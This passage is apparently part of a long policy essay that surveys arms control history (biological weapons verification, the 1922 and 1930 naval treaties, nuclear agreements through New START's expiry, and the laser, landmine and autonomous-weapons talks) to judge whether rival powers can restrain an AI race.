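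Inspections might have weakened the case for cheating, but only somewhat. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured the former American germ laboratories, which were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial. His complaint was reasonable, because visiting a laboratory can show that work has stopped there but not that it has stopped elsewhere. An official who wants a weapons programme can therefore always claim that the rival is hiding one at another site.

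### The inspection protocol that failed in 2001

The Soviet revelations, and the discovery of Iraq's germ weapons after the 1991 Gulf War, persuaded members to try to add inspections. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which countries would declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them and submit to investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the new administration of President George W. Bush rejected the draft protocol. American officials argued that the visits would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

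The first objection was reasonable. A state can hide a germ programme in a building that looks like any other laboratory, and even good intelligence can mislead. Lewis recalls that the United States bombed a medicine factory in Sudan in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to banned weapons. But the Soviet programme ran dozens of sites for twenty years, and regular visits would have made that harder. Unlike the Soviet Union, the United States had kept the ban, but its objections ended the attempt to enforce it because the other members did not want to go on without the Americans. The treaty still has no inspectors.

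### The American proposal for AI verification

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than twenty years of American opposition to verification. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged other governments to use the political opening instead of picking over the details.

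The United States gave few details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that it submitted no working paper when members met in Geneva that December. At a lunchtime event, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help countries fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said that AI could also "possibly support eventual verification measures", but he described no such system. He closed by calling for new thinking on verification, without mentioning AI. Russia blocked the agenda of the members' annual meeting, which ended after a day.

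The talks continued in 2026 and covered seven subjects, including compliance and verification. After the August session, members had only five negotiating days left to finish their recommendations for a review conference in 2027, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). They had made progress on a body to follow new science but still disagreed sharply about controls on the transfer of materials and technology.

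AI might well help analysts to spot odd purchases or gaps in a declaration, but it would not have got inspectors into the facility at Sverdlovsk. Lewis makes the more general point that technical safeguards still need the political consent of everyone involved, and he sees little sign that Russia or China wants serious talks with the United States about the risks of AI.

### Keeping a ban while the rival cheats

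People who cite the BWC in arguments about AI usually say that it failed, and it did fail to stop a determined violator. The Soviet Union signed it, broke it from the first day it was in force and was never punished. If the same thing happened with a treaty on superintelligence, it could be catastrophic, so nobody should propose one that relies on promises alone.

But the side that kept the rules did not lose, although the race argument also predicts that it would. For about twenty years the United States had no offensive germ weapons while its main enemy, the Soviet Union, had the largest programme in history. The United States suffered no military defeat as a result. The Soviet Union got no visible diplomatic advantage from weapons it could not admit to having, and the people known to have died at Sverdlovsk were its own citizens.

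Some of this was luck, because the Soviet weapons were meant for a major war that never came. Zilinskas believes that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for an attack on their people, livestock and crops. Still, American leaders had good reason to accept the risk even without knowing how the Cold War would end. They could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, and germs are unreliable on a battlefield. Lewis describes them as easy to make but hard to use, and as likely to infect the attacker as the enemy.

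Advanced AI may be different on both counts. A government could use it every day, in its economy, its intelligence services and its weapons design, without waiting for a war or risking an epidemic among its own troops. Each gain could also help produce the next, whereas a stockpile of anthrax does not help a country build better fighter aircraft. American restraint was safe because the Soviet germ programme did not threaten the US nuclear deterrent. A secret AI programme that produced a decisive advantage would remove that protection, which is Ash's worry about AGI.

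The comparison works better for narrower rules. Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop their AI companies from releasing models that help people make pathogens, and China secretly ignored the agreement. Americans would face a greater danger from terrorists, but they would not be safer if the United States had released such models too. The United States would lose little military strength by keeping the rule, just as it lost little by giving up germ weapons in 1969. It would risk far more by trusting China to observe a halt to all frontier AI development.

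## Battleships and nuclear missiles: agreements that capped an arms race while it ran

Battleships were central to the great powers' war plans, as nuclear missiles were a generation later, yet rivals agreed to limit both while still competing. These agreements are therefore better evidence against the race argument than the bans on chemical and biological weapons, which were never central to a great power's war plans. But most of the agreements limited only quantities, and governments kept competing in whatever the limits left out.

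### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning huge new battleships. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington naval conference by proposing that the three navies scrap 66 large warships, including 30 American ones. Some were old, but others were still under construction, including the battleship *Washington*, which the United States later sank unfinished as a gunnery target.

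The five powers that signed the treaty in February 1922 accepted limits on the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers (capital ships). No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building one for ten years.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Equivalent in ships of 35,000 tons | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
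|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 15 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 9 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 5 | 60,000 |

The first three figures give the treaty's 5:5:3 ratio. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers were reading its telegrams and learned that Tokyo would settle for 60%, so Hughes held firm. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, and Japan made a similar promise about its outlying islands. An American fleet sailing from Hawaii would then have no strong base near Japan, so a smaller Japanese fleet would be adequate for defence.

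Cost was the main reason for the agreement. The navy took about a third of Japan's national budget, Britain was deep in debt, and Congress did not want to pay for the fleet that American admirals had planned. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but its voters had little interest in a building race.

The treaty had no inspectors, but nobody could secretly add a battleship to a fleet, because each one took several years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés and journalists could watch. A ship's weight was harder to check. In 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* stopped at Gibraltar for repairs, and the British discovered that she was well over the weight limit for her class.

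### Cruisers, carriers and the 1930 London treaty

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller and faster than battleships. It only barred cruisers from exceeding 10,000 tons or carrying guns larger than 8 inches. Navies soon treated these maximums as the standard. Japan alone laid down twelve heavy cruisers between 1922 and 1928.

Britain, the United States and Japan tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed. Britain wanted many small cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ones that could cross the Pacific. The three countries reached a compromise in London in April 1930. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and also limited light cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan's allowance was about 70% of the American one in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal to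 it in submarines.

Naval designers then looked for gaps in the London treaty. The treaty defined a light cruiser by the size of its guns, so Japan built the *Mogami* class with fifteen 6.1-inch guns in mountings that could later take 8-inch ones, and switched to the larger guns once the treaties had lapsed. The treaty also exempted most warships under 600 tons, and Japan put so many weapons on its small torpedo boats that one, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in 1934.

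The Washington treaty openly allowed the most important substitute for the battleship, the aircraft carrier. It let the United States and Japan each finish two of their cancelled capital ships as carriers. Japan's two, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Carriers would probably have replaced battleships anyway, but the treaty gave both navies large hulls to experiment with and a reason to do so.

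### Japan's exit

Many Japanese officers resented the ratio as an official statement that their country was inferior. In November 1930 a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who had forced the London treaty through over the objections of the navy's general staff. Hamaguchi died the following year. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, the officers who supported the treaties lost most of their influence.

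In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and the limits ended on 31 December 1936. Japanese designers were already working on the battleship *Yamato*, which weighed nearly twice the treaty limit and carried 18.1-inch guns.

The Japanese officers who favoured the treaties, known as the Treaty Faction, had argued that the ratio restricted the United States more than Japan, because American industry could build far more than five ships for every three of Japan's. They were proved right in July 1940, when Congress voted to enlarge the American fleet by about 70%, which Japan had no hope of matching. The limits had held back the leader and helped the challenger, as supporters of the race argument usually assume, but Japan walked out anyway because its leaders cared about equal status and wanted to expand in Asia.

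Keeping the rules put the United States at only a limited disadvantage. Japan began the war with the stronger fleet in the Pacific, but this was partly because Congress had for years declined to fund all the ships the treaties allowed. Japan's two years' notice of withdrawal also gave the other powers time to respond. A lead in AI might grow too quickly for a notice period to help much.

### The Baruch Plan

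The first attempt to control nuclear weapons went far beyond a cap. On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect every country. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

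The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and controls would follow. At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the vote had no practical effect without Soviet agreement.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss this failure. Among these, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and American domestic politics.

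The order of the steps was a serious problem. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its bomb project while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building bombs. The CWC later avoided this problem by making both sides destroy their weapons in stages. But a better timetable would probably not have saved Baruch's plan. Stalin was already building a bomb with the help of spies, and he had little reason to give it up for a promise from a country that had just used two atomic bombs.

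Some AI researchers have revived the plan's idea of an international body with a monopoly on the most dangerous work. The plan shows that a leading power can offer to share control of a decisive technology, but it also suggests that a rival will distrust such an offer until it has caught up.

### The test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. They set up a direct communications link the following June. On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet Union responded well, and negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty in less than two weeks that July.

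*Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) recommends using a Cold War method called graduated reciprocation for AI. One side publicly makes a limited concession, then waits to see whether the other returns it before going further. Kennedy's announcement is a good example. He risked little, since he could have resumed testing if Moscow had ignored him.

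The two governments had been discussing a complete test ban since 1958. They could not agree on inspections, which they needed to tell small underground tests from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. The 1963 treaty avoided the dispute by banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but hardly slowed the arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more after the treaty than before. France and China refused to sign.

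The superpowers also both wanted to keep the bomb from other countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the five nuclear-weapon states will negotiate in good faith to end the arms race.

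Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Today nine do. Of those, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is part of the reason the number is so low, along with American promises to defend allies and the cost of a bomb programme.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricted countries other than the superpowers, though it is often cited as a case of rivals regulating a dangerous technology. The superpowers' own arsenals kept growing until the 1980s. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

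### SALT I, the ABM Treaty and national technical means

On 26 May 1972 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the first agreements that limited the superpowers' own nuclear missiles. The agreements, usually called SALT I, came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side's missile defences to two areas, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptor missiles at each. Although interceptors are defensive, they encourage the other side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. A country that could block most of a weakened enemy's retaliation might also be tempted to strike first.

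A separate Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and 656 launch tubes on submarines. The Soviet Union had more of both, but the United States had more bombers, which the agreement did not cover.

The Soviet Union still rejected foreign inspectors, so both agreements relied on "national technical means", the equipment a country uses to observe its rival from outside, such as photographic satellites, radars, and ships or ground stations that pick up signals from missile tests. Spy satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960. The agreements made this spying acceptable, since each side promised not to interfere with the other's equipment or deliberately hide what it was meant to observe. A joint commission dealt with complaints.

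Satellites could count silos and submarines well. In 1983 American satellites also spotted a major violation, a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. Moscow claimed for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. Satellites could not detect the illegal Soviet germ programme of the same period.

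### How multiple warheads defeated the cap

SALT I limited launchers, but satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a missile. Before the talks began, the United States had tested missiles that could each release several warheads and aim them at different targets. These warheads are called MIRVs, for multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles.

The table shows what the United States did with its 1,710 launchers during the 1970s.

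| Missile | Launchers | Targets each could hit | Total targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II and Minuteman II | 504 | 1 | 504 |
| Minuteman III | 550 | 3 | 1,650 |
| Polaris (on submarines) | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| Poseidon (on submarines) | 496 | about 10 | about 4,960 |
| **Total** | **1,710** | | **about 7,270** |

If each missile could hit only one target, the same force could have hit 1,710. The United States more than quadrupled the number of targets it could hit without adding a launcher or breaking the agreement.

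The Soviet Union first tested MIRVs in 1973 and began to deploy them in 1975. Its missiles were bigger than the American ones and could carry more. SALT I let it keep 308 silos for its heaviest missiles, which eventually carried up to ten warheads each, or about 3,080 in all.

MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. With single-warhead missiles, it must use two missiles to destroy one, so it disarms itself faster than its enemy. With ten warheads on each missile, one missile can destroy five. The United States had introduced MIRVs, but by the late 1970s its officials worried that the Soviet Union could use them to destroy most American silos with a fraction of its force.

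The negotiators had discussed banning MIRVs. In 1970 the United States proposed to forbid both testing and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union proposed to forbid production and deployment but not testing. Each proposal suited the country that made it, because a test ban would have frozen the American lead, while continued testing would have let Soviet engineers catch up. Neither side pushed hard for a compromise. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought more carefully about a world full of MIRVs.

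A ban on flight tests was probably the last good chance to stop multiple-warhead missiles, since radar could detect the tests and no military would rely on a missile it had never tested. Once a design had passed its tests, anyone checking from a distance had to assume that every missile of that type carried its full load of warheads. The SALT II treaty of 1979 used this counting rule, and both sides broadly kept to the treaty for several years, though the United States never ratified it. The cap on launchers failed because it limited the launchers that satellites could count but not the warheads that made the missiles dangerous. A compute cap on AI could fail in the same way if developers learned to train stronger models with less compute.

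### The INF Treaty of 1987

From the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO decided in 1979 to offer talks and, if they failed, to station new American missiles in Europe. When the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983, the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987.

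The INF Treaty banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. By June 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, a total of 2,692.

After decades of refusing, Moscow accepted foreign inspectors on its territory. They watched missiles being crushed, burned or blown up, and made short-notice visits to bases. Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors permanently at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The Americans needed inspectors at the Votkinsk factory, in Russia, because it still made a legal long-range missile that resembled the SS-20. The inspections continued until 2001.

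A complete ban is easier to check than a cap because a single forbidden missile proves a violation, and nobody has to know the total. But the treaty did not cover missiles on ships or aircraft, and each country could keep the nuclear warheads it removed from its missiles.

New leadership in Moscow probably did more than the American missiles to bring about the INF Treaty. Defenders of NATO's policy can point out that Moscow agreed only after the missiles had arrived, as evidence that matching a rival can lead to a deal. But in 1983, when Yuri Andropov was the Soviet leader, the same missiles led only to a Soviet walkout from the talks. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and thought his predecessors had been foolish to deploy the SS-20.

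### The expiry of New START

The superpowers agreed to much deeper cuts as the Cold War ended. The last treaty in this series, New START, took effect in February 2011. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Unlike SALT I, it limited warheads directly, and inspectors could check how many a particular missile carried. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year.

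The other agreements had already begun to break down. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea. In 2019 it left the INF Treaty, after years of accusing Russia of deploying a forbidden cruise missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never been a party, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the Covid pandemic and never resumed. McNamara notes that Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year into its full-scale war in Ukraine, though it promised to respect the numerical limits.

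New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal extension. Two days later, in their arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two countries worked out a new agreement. Trump's secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

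When the six months had passed, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that the two governments were not discussing the subject. In September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, a formula Reagan and Gorbachev first used in 1985. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no limits, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin acknowledged afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

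Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the result useful but "woefully insufficient". He wants the three countries, along with Britain and France, to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. A freeze would be quicker to agree than a treaty, but China would have to stop a build-up that is well under way.

### Why China stays out

China has about 620 nuclear warheads, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia. These are estimates for January 2026 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by the news site Vesti.az. China's total has roughly doubled since 2020.

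Beijing's main argument is that the two largest powers should make deep cuts first. On 16 October 2026 Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said that China's forces were in a completely different class and that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible, according to the Chinese site iFeng. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office, sets out the rest of the government's case. It says that China would never use nuclear weapons first, keeps only the minimum it needs and does not compete with anyone in numbers. It also objects to American missile defences.

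China argues that openness about intentions matters more than openness about numbers. This argument is convenient for a country with something to hide, but a small nuclear force does have more to fear from inspectors. If an enemy knew where all the missiles were, it might be able to destroy them in a first strike. The United States and Russia have less to worry about because they have so many missiles.

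China's promise not to compete in numbers is hard to reconcile with the recent growth of its arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) says the white paper gives only a limited view of the reasons for the build-up. China may want to be sure that enough missiles would survive an American attack and get past American defences. It may also want to come closer to nuclear equality with the United States.

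The gap in numbers makes any three-way cap difficult. If all three countries had the same limit, say New START's 1,550 deployed warheads, China could legally more than double its present total. If the limits preserved the present ratio, China would accept permanent inferiority, much as Japan did in 1922. Trump told Fox News before the summit that China had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 warheads, and that this was hard for him to do. Such a cut would still leave the United States with almost five times as many warheads as China has now.

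The two governments last held formal talks on nuclear arms control in November 2023. China declined to continue them because of American arms sales to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not limit the weapons themselves. In 2026 officials have met quietly to discuss American allegations that China has resumed nuclear testing. Xi did not repeat the demand for American and Russian cuts in his published remarks in Shenzhen. The omission could be a small change of policy, but he was hosting a summit about peace, and his foreign ministry had restated the demand five weeks earlier.

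## Blinding lasers, landmines and autonomous weapons: bans sought through weapons conventions

Governments negotiate many of the limits on ordinary battlefield weapons under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which lets members add a protocol for each weapon they want to restrict. Its 128 members, including the United States, China and Russia, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. They agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995. They could not agree to ban landmines, so a group of governments banned them outside the CCW. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention, have been on the members' agenda since 2013.

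### The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. A laser strong enough to disable a gunsight can also burn the retina of the soldier looking through it. In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed outlawing the use of lasers against people. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the ICRC, recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that most governments thought such weapons were science fiction.

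By 1995 the United States and China were close to selling or fielding blinding lasers. The campaign group Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American programmes, of which the most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, mounted on an M16 rifle. Its official purpose was to find and jam enemy optics, but it could blind people permanently at up to a kilometre. That spring China's state arms maker, Norinco, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers as a major use.

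These products helped the campaign for a ban, because governments could no longer treat the problem as distant. In January 1995 the United States was the only country at the preparatory talks to oppose any protocol. In July, 51 members of Congress asked the Pentagon to change its mind. On 31 August the United States approved a production contract for the rifle-mounted laser, and the next day Defense Secretary William Perry banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon cancelled the weapon on 12 October, and CCW members adopted the protocol in Vienna on 13 October.

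The ICRC had wanted a rule against blinding as a method of warfare, whatever the weapon. The final text is narrower. It prohibits using or transferring a particular kind of laser, and each part of the definition excludes some cases.

| Element of the ban | What stays legal |
|---|---|
| Only use and transfer | Making and keeping blinding lasers |
| "Specifically designed" to blind, even as one function among several | Range-finders and other lasers that blind by accident |
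| "Permanent" blindness | Dazzlers, which overwhelm the eye for a short time |
| "Unenhanced vision" | Lasers aimed at optical equipment, even if someone is looking through it |

Campaigners objected most to the last exemption, because many of the soldiers an enemy would want to blind are looking through a sight or binoculars. *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995) reports that the United States and Britain insisted on it. They feared that a soldier using a range-finder might otherwise face a war crimes charge.

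A Pentagon official, Jan Lodal, explained the American reversal by saying that blinding made many people uncomfortable and met "no ascertainable military requirements". Yet the army, the marines and the special forces had all drawn up requirements for small laser weapons by 1992. But the protocol's wording let them keep nearly every laser they cared about, and Norinco's leaflet was a sign that American gunners and pilots would soon be targets themselves. China's reasons are harder to document. The ban on transfers deprived Norinco of an export product, which it reportedly stopped making around 2000, but China could still use lasers against enemy optics. China ratified the protocol in 1998, Russia in 1999 and the United States in 2009.

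When the protocol took effect in July 1998, the ICRC announced that blinding lasers were the first weapon since exploding bullets in 1868 to be outlawed before reaching the battlefield (statement reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force*, 1998). The ICRC overlooked the 1899 ban on gas shells, which failed. The laser ban has done much better, since no army is known to have adopted blinding lasers on any scale. Research continued, however. Human Rights Watch (1998) found that the Pentagon had cancelled several programmes but appeared to be modifying others for use as dazzlers.

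### The 1997 landmine treaty

The Vienna conference had met mainly to tighten the CCW's rules on landmines, which were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, often long after the fighting had ended. It deadlocked, and in May 1996 members agreed only on modest improvements, such as requiring anti-personnel mines to be detectable. That October Canada invited governments to write a complete ban outside the CCW, where no country would have a veto.

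Negotiators finished the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa in December. The treaty forbids members to use, make, hold or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. President Clinton had asked for exceptions for Korea and for anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines. The other negotiators refused, so he did not sign. China and Russia did not join either.

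About 160 states still belong to the mine ban treaty, and members have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The treaty may also have influenced the United States, which has hardly used anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, although President Biden supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. It has not restrained Russia, which has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine since 2022.

### The withdrawals on Russia's border

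In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed more freedom in how they defended the alliance's eastern edge. They also wanted to signal that they would use every necessary means. Finland announced a plan to leave two weeks later, for similar reasons. The three Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026.

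The treaty does not let a member withdraw during a war, so Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, which the treaty does not provide for either.

These withdrawals are good evidence for a limited form of the race argument. Countries gave up a weapon that a stronger neighbour kept, and they wanted it back when that neighbour became more dangerous. The war in Ukraine had also shown that minefields can stop an armoured attack. Still, the five had been bound by the ban for between 13 and 22 years, and they left openly, with six months' notice. Estonia said it had no plans to acquire or use mines. Norway, which also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, stayed in the treaty, so bordering Russia was not enough on its own to make a country leave.

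### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which approved eleven non-binding principles in 2019. The consensus rule made even routine business fragile. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reported that the members' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes because delegations skipped the general debate and went straight to the final report.

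Most governments now favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the rest. The experts' draft of July 2026 followed this approach and prohibited any autonomous weapon whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For the rest, it required human judgement and control, realistic testing, and predictable behaviour.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but identified two serious gaps. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, although a machine may not recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. The experts had also removed a rule that would have allowed autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Without that rule, a weapon could attack a bus because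 soldiers had used it earlier, even if it was carrying civilians again.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after a few delegations forced late deletions. It includes the first agreed description of an autonomous weapon. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. That closes the kind of loophole that the words "specifically designed" left in the laser protocol. But the description only describes the weapons, and Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new legal obligations.

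### The positions of the United States, Russia and China

Russia sees no need for new law. Its delegate said in September that the laws of war already apply in full, that autonomous weapons could make attacks less harmful to civilians, and that each state should decide how to keep humans in control. At the same meeting, the United States praised the experts' work and asked for more of it. The United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records the US delegate calling for a multi-year mandate, specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These measures could be useful, but they would not require the United States to give anything up.

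China has kept its options open. It supports a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe", a phrase quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). In November 2025, when 156 states backed a UN resolution urging progress towards an agreement, China abstained, while the United States and Russia voted against. (Trump and Xi have a separate understanding on human involvement, reached outside the Geneva talks.)

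At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, the members had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who chaired the relevant committee, suggested finishing the draft by 2028 instead (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

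Neither proposal was adopted. The talks ran through the last night and ended just before 5am on 21 November, after delegates failed to overcome Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The conference then told the experts to draft "an instrument" by consensus in 2027 and 2028. Members will decide whether it should be binding only after it is drafted, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots were disappointed. The experts now have a mandate to write rules, not just discuss their possible content, but Russia and the United States can still block the result or agree to it only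 if it is voluntary.

### How China's definition narrows the ban

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) lists five basic characteristics of an "unacceptable" weapon and proposes a legal ban on weapons that have all five. The table applies this test to three imaginary drones.

| Characteristic | Hunts tanks until its operator recalls it | Attacks anyone in an area and cannot be recalled | Does the same and also learns new behaviour beyond what people expect |
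|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | No | Yes | Yes |
| Impossible to stop | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kills regardless of target | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evolves beyond human expectations | No | No | Yes |
| **Meets China's test for a ban?** | **No** | **No** | **Yes** |

The second drone falls outside the proposed ban only because its software does not change. China would not call it acceptable either, because humans must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, so the drone fits neither category. Existing rules on indiscriminate attacks would prohibit using it against a mixed crowd of soldiers and civilians.

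Hardly any general would want the third drone, because nobody could stop it from killing his own troops. China would therefore give up almost nothing it might plan to use. The first drone is much closer to what armies are developing, and China would let each country choose its own safeguards for it. The Lieber Institute article finds no change in the test through the 2025 talks. China did make a small concession in September 2026 by joining the consensus on the broader description, but agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is does not commit it to banning more of them.

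China's paper names the blinding laser protocol as the model for its ban. The comparison fits in a way Beijing may not have intended, because the protocol also let the major powers keep the weapons they valued.

### What armies are building

Armies want autonomy partly because radio jamming can make a remotely piloted drone useless by cutting its link to the pilot. A drone that can recognise a target can finish the attack without that link. Autonomy also lets one person launch many drones at once. Russia and Ukraine use drones that can steer themselves through the last part of an attack, and in 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian model, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets by itself. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and armed robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025. The United States used AI to help select targets in its 2026 war with Iran, though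 a system that recommends targets to people is not in itself an autonomous weapon.

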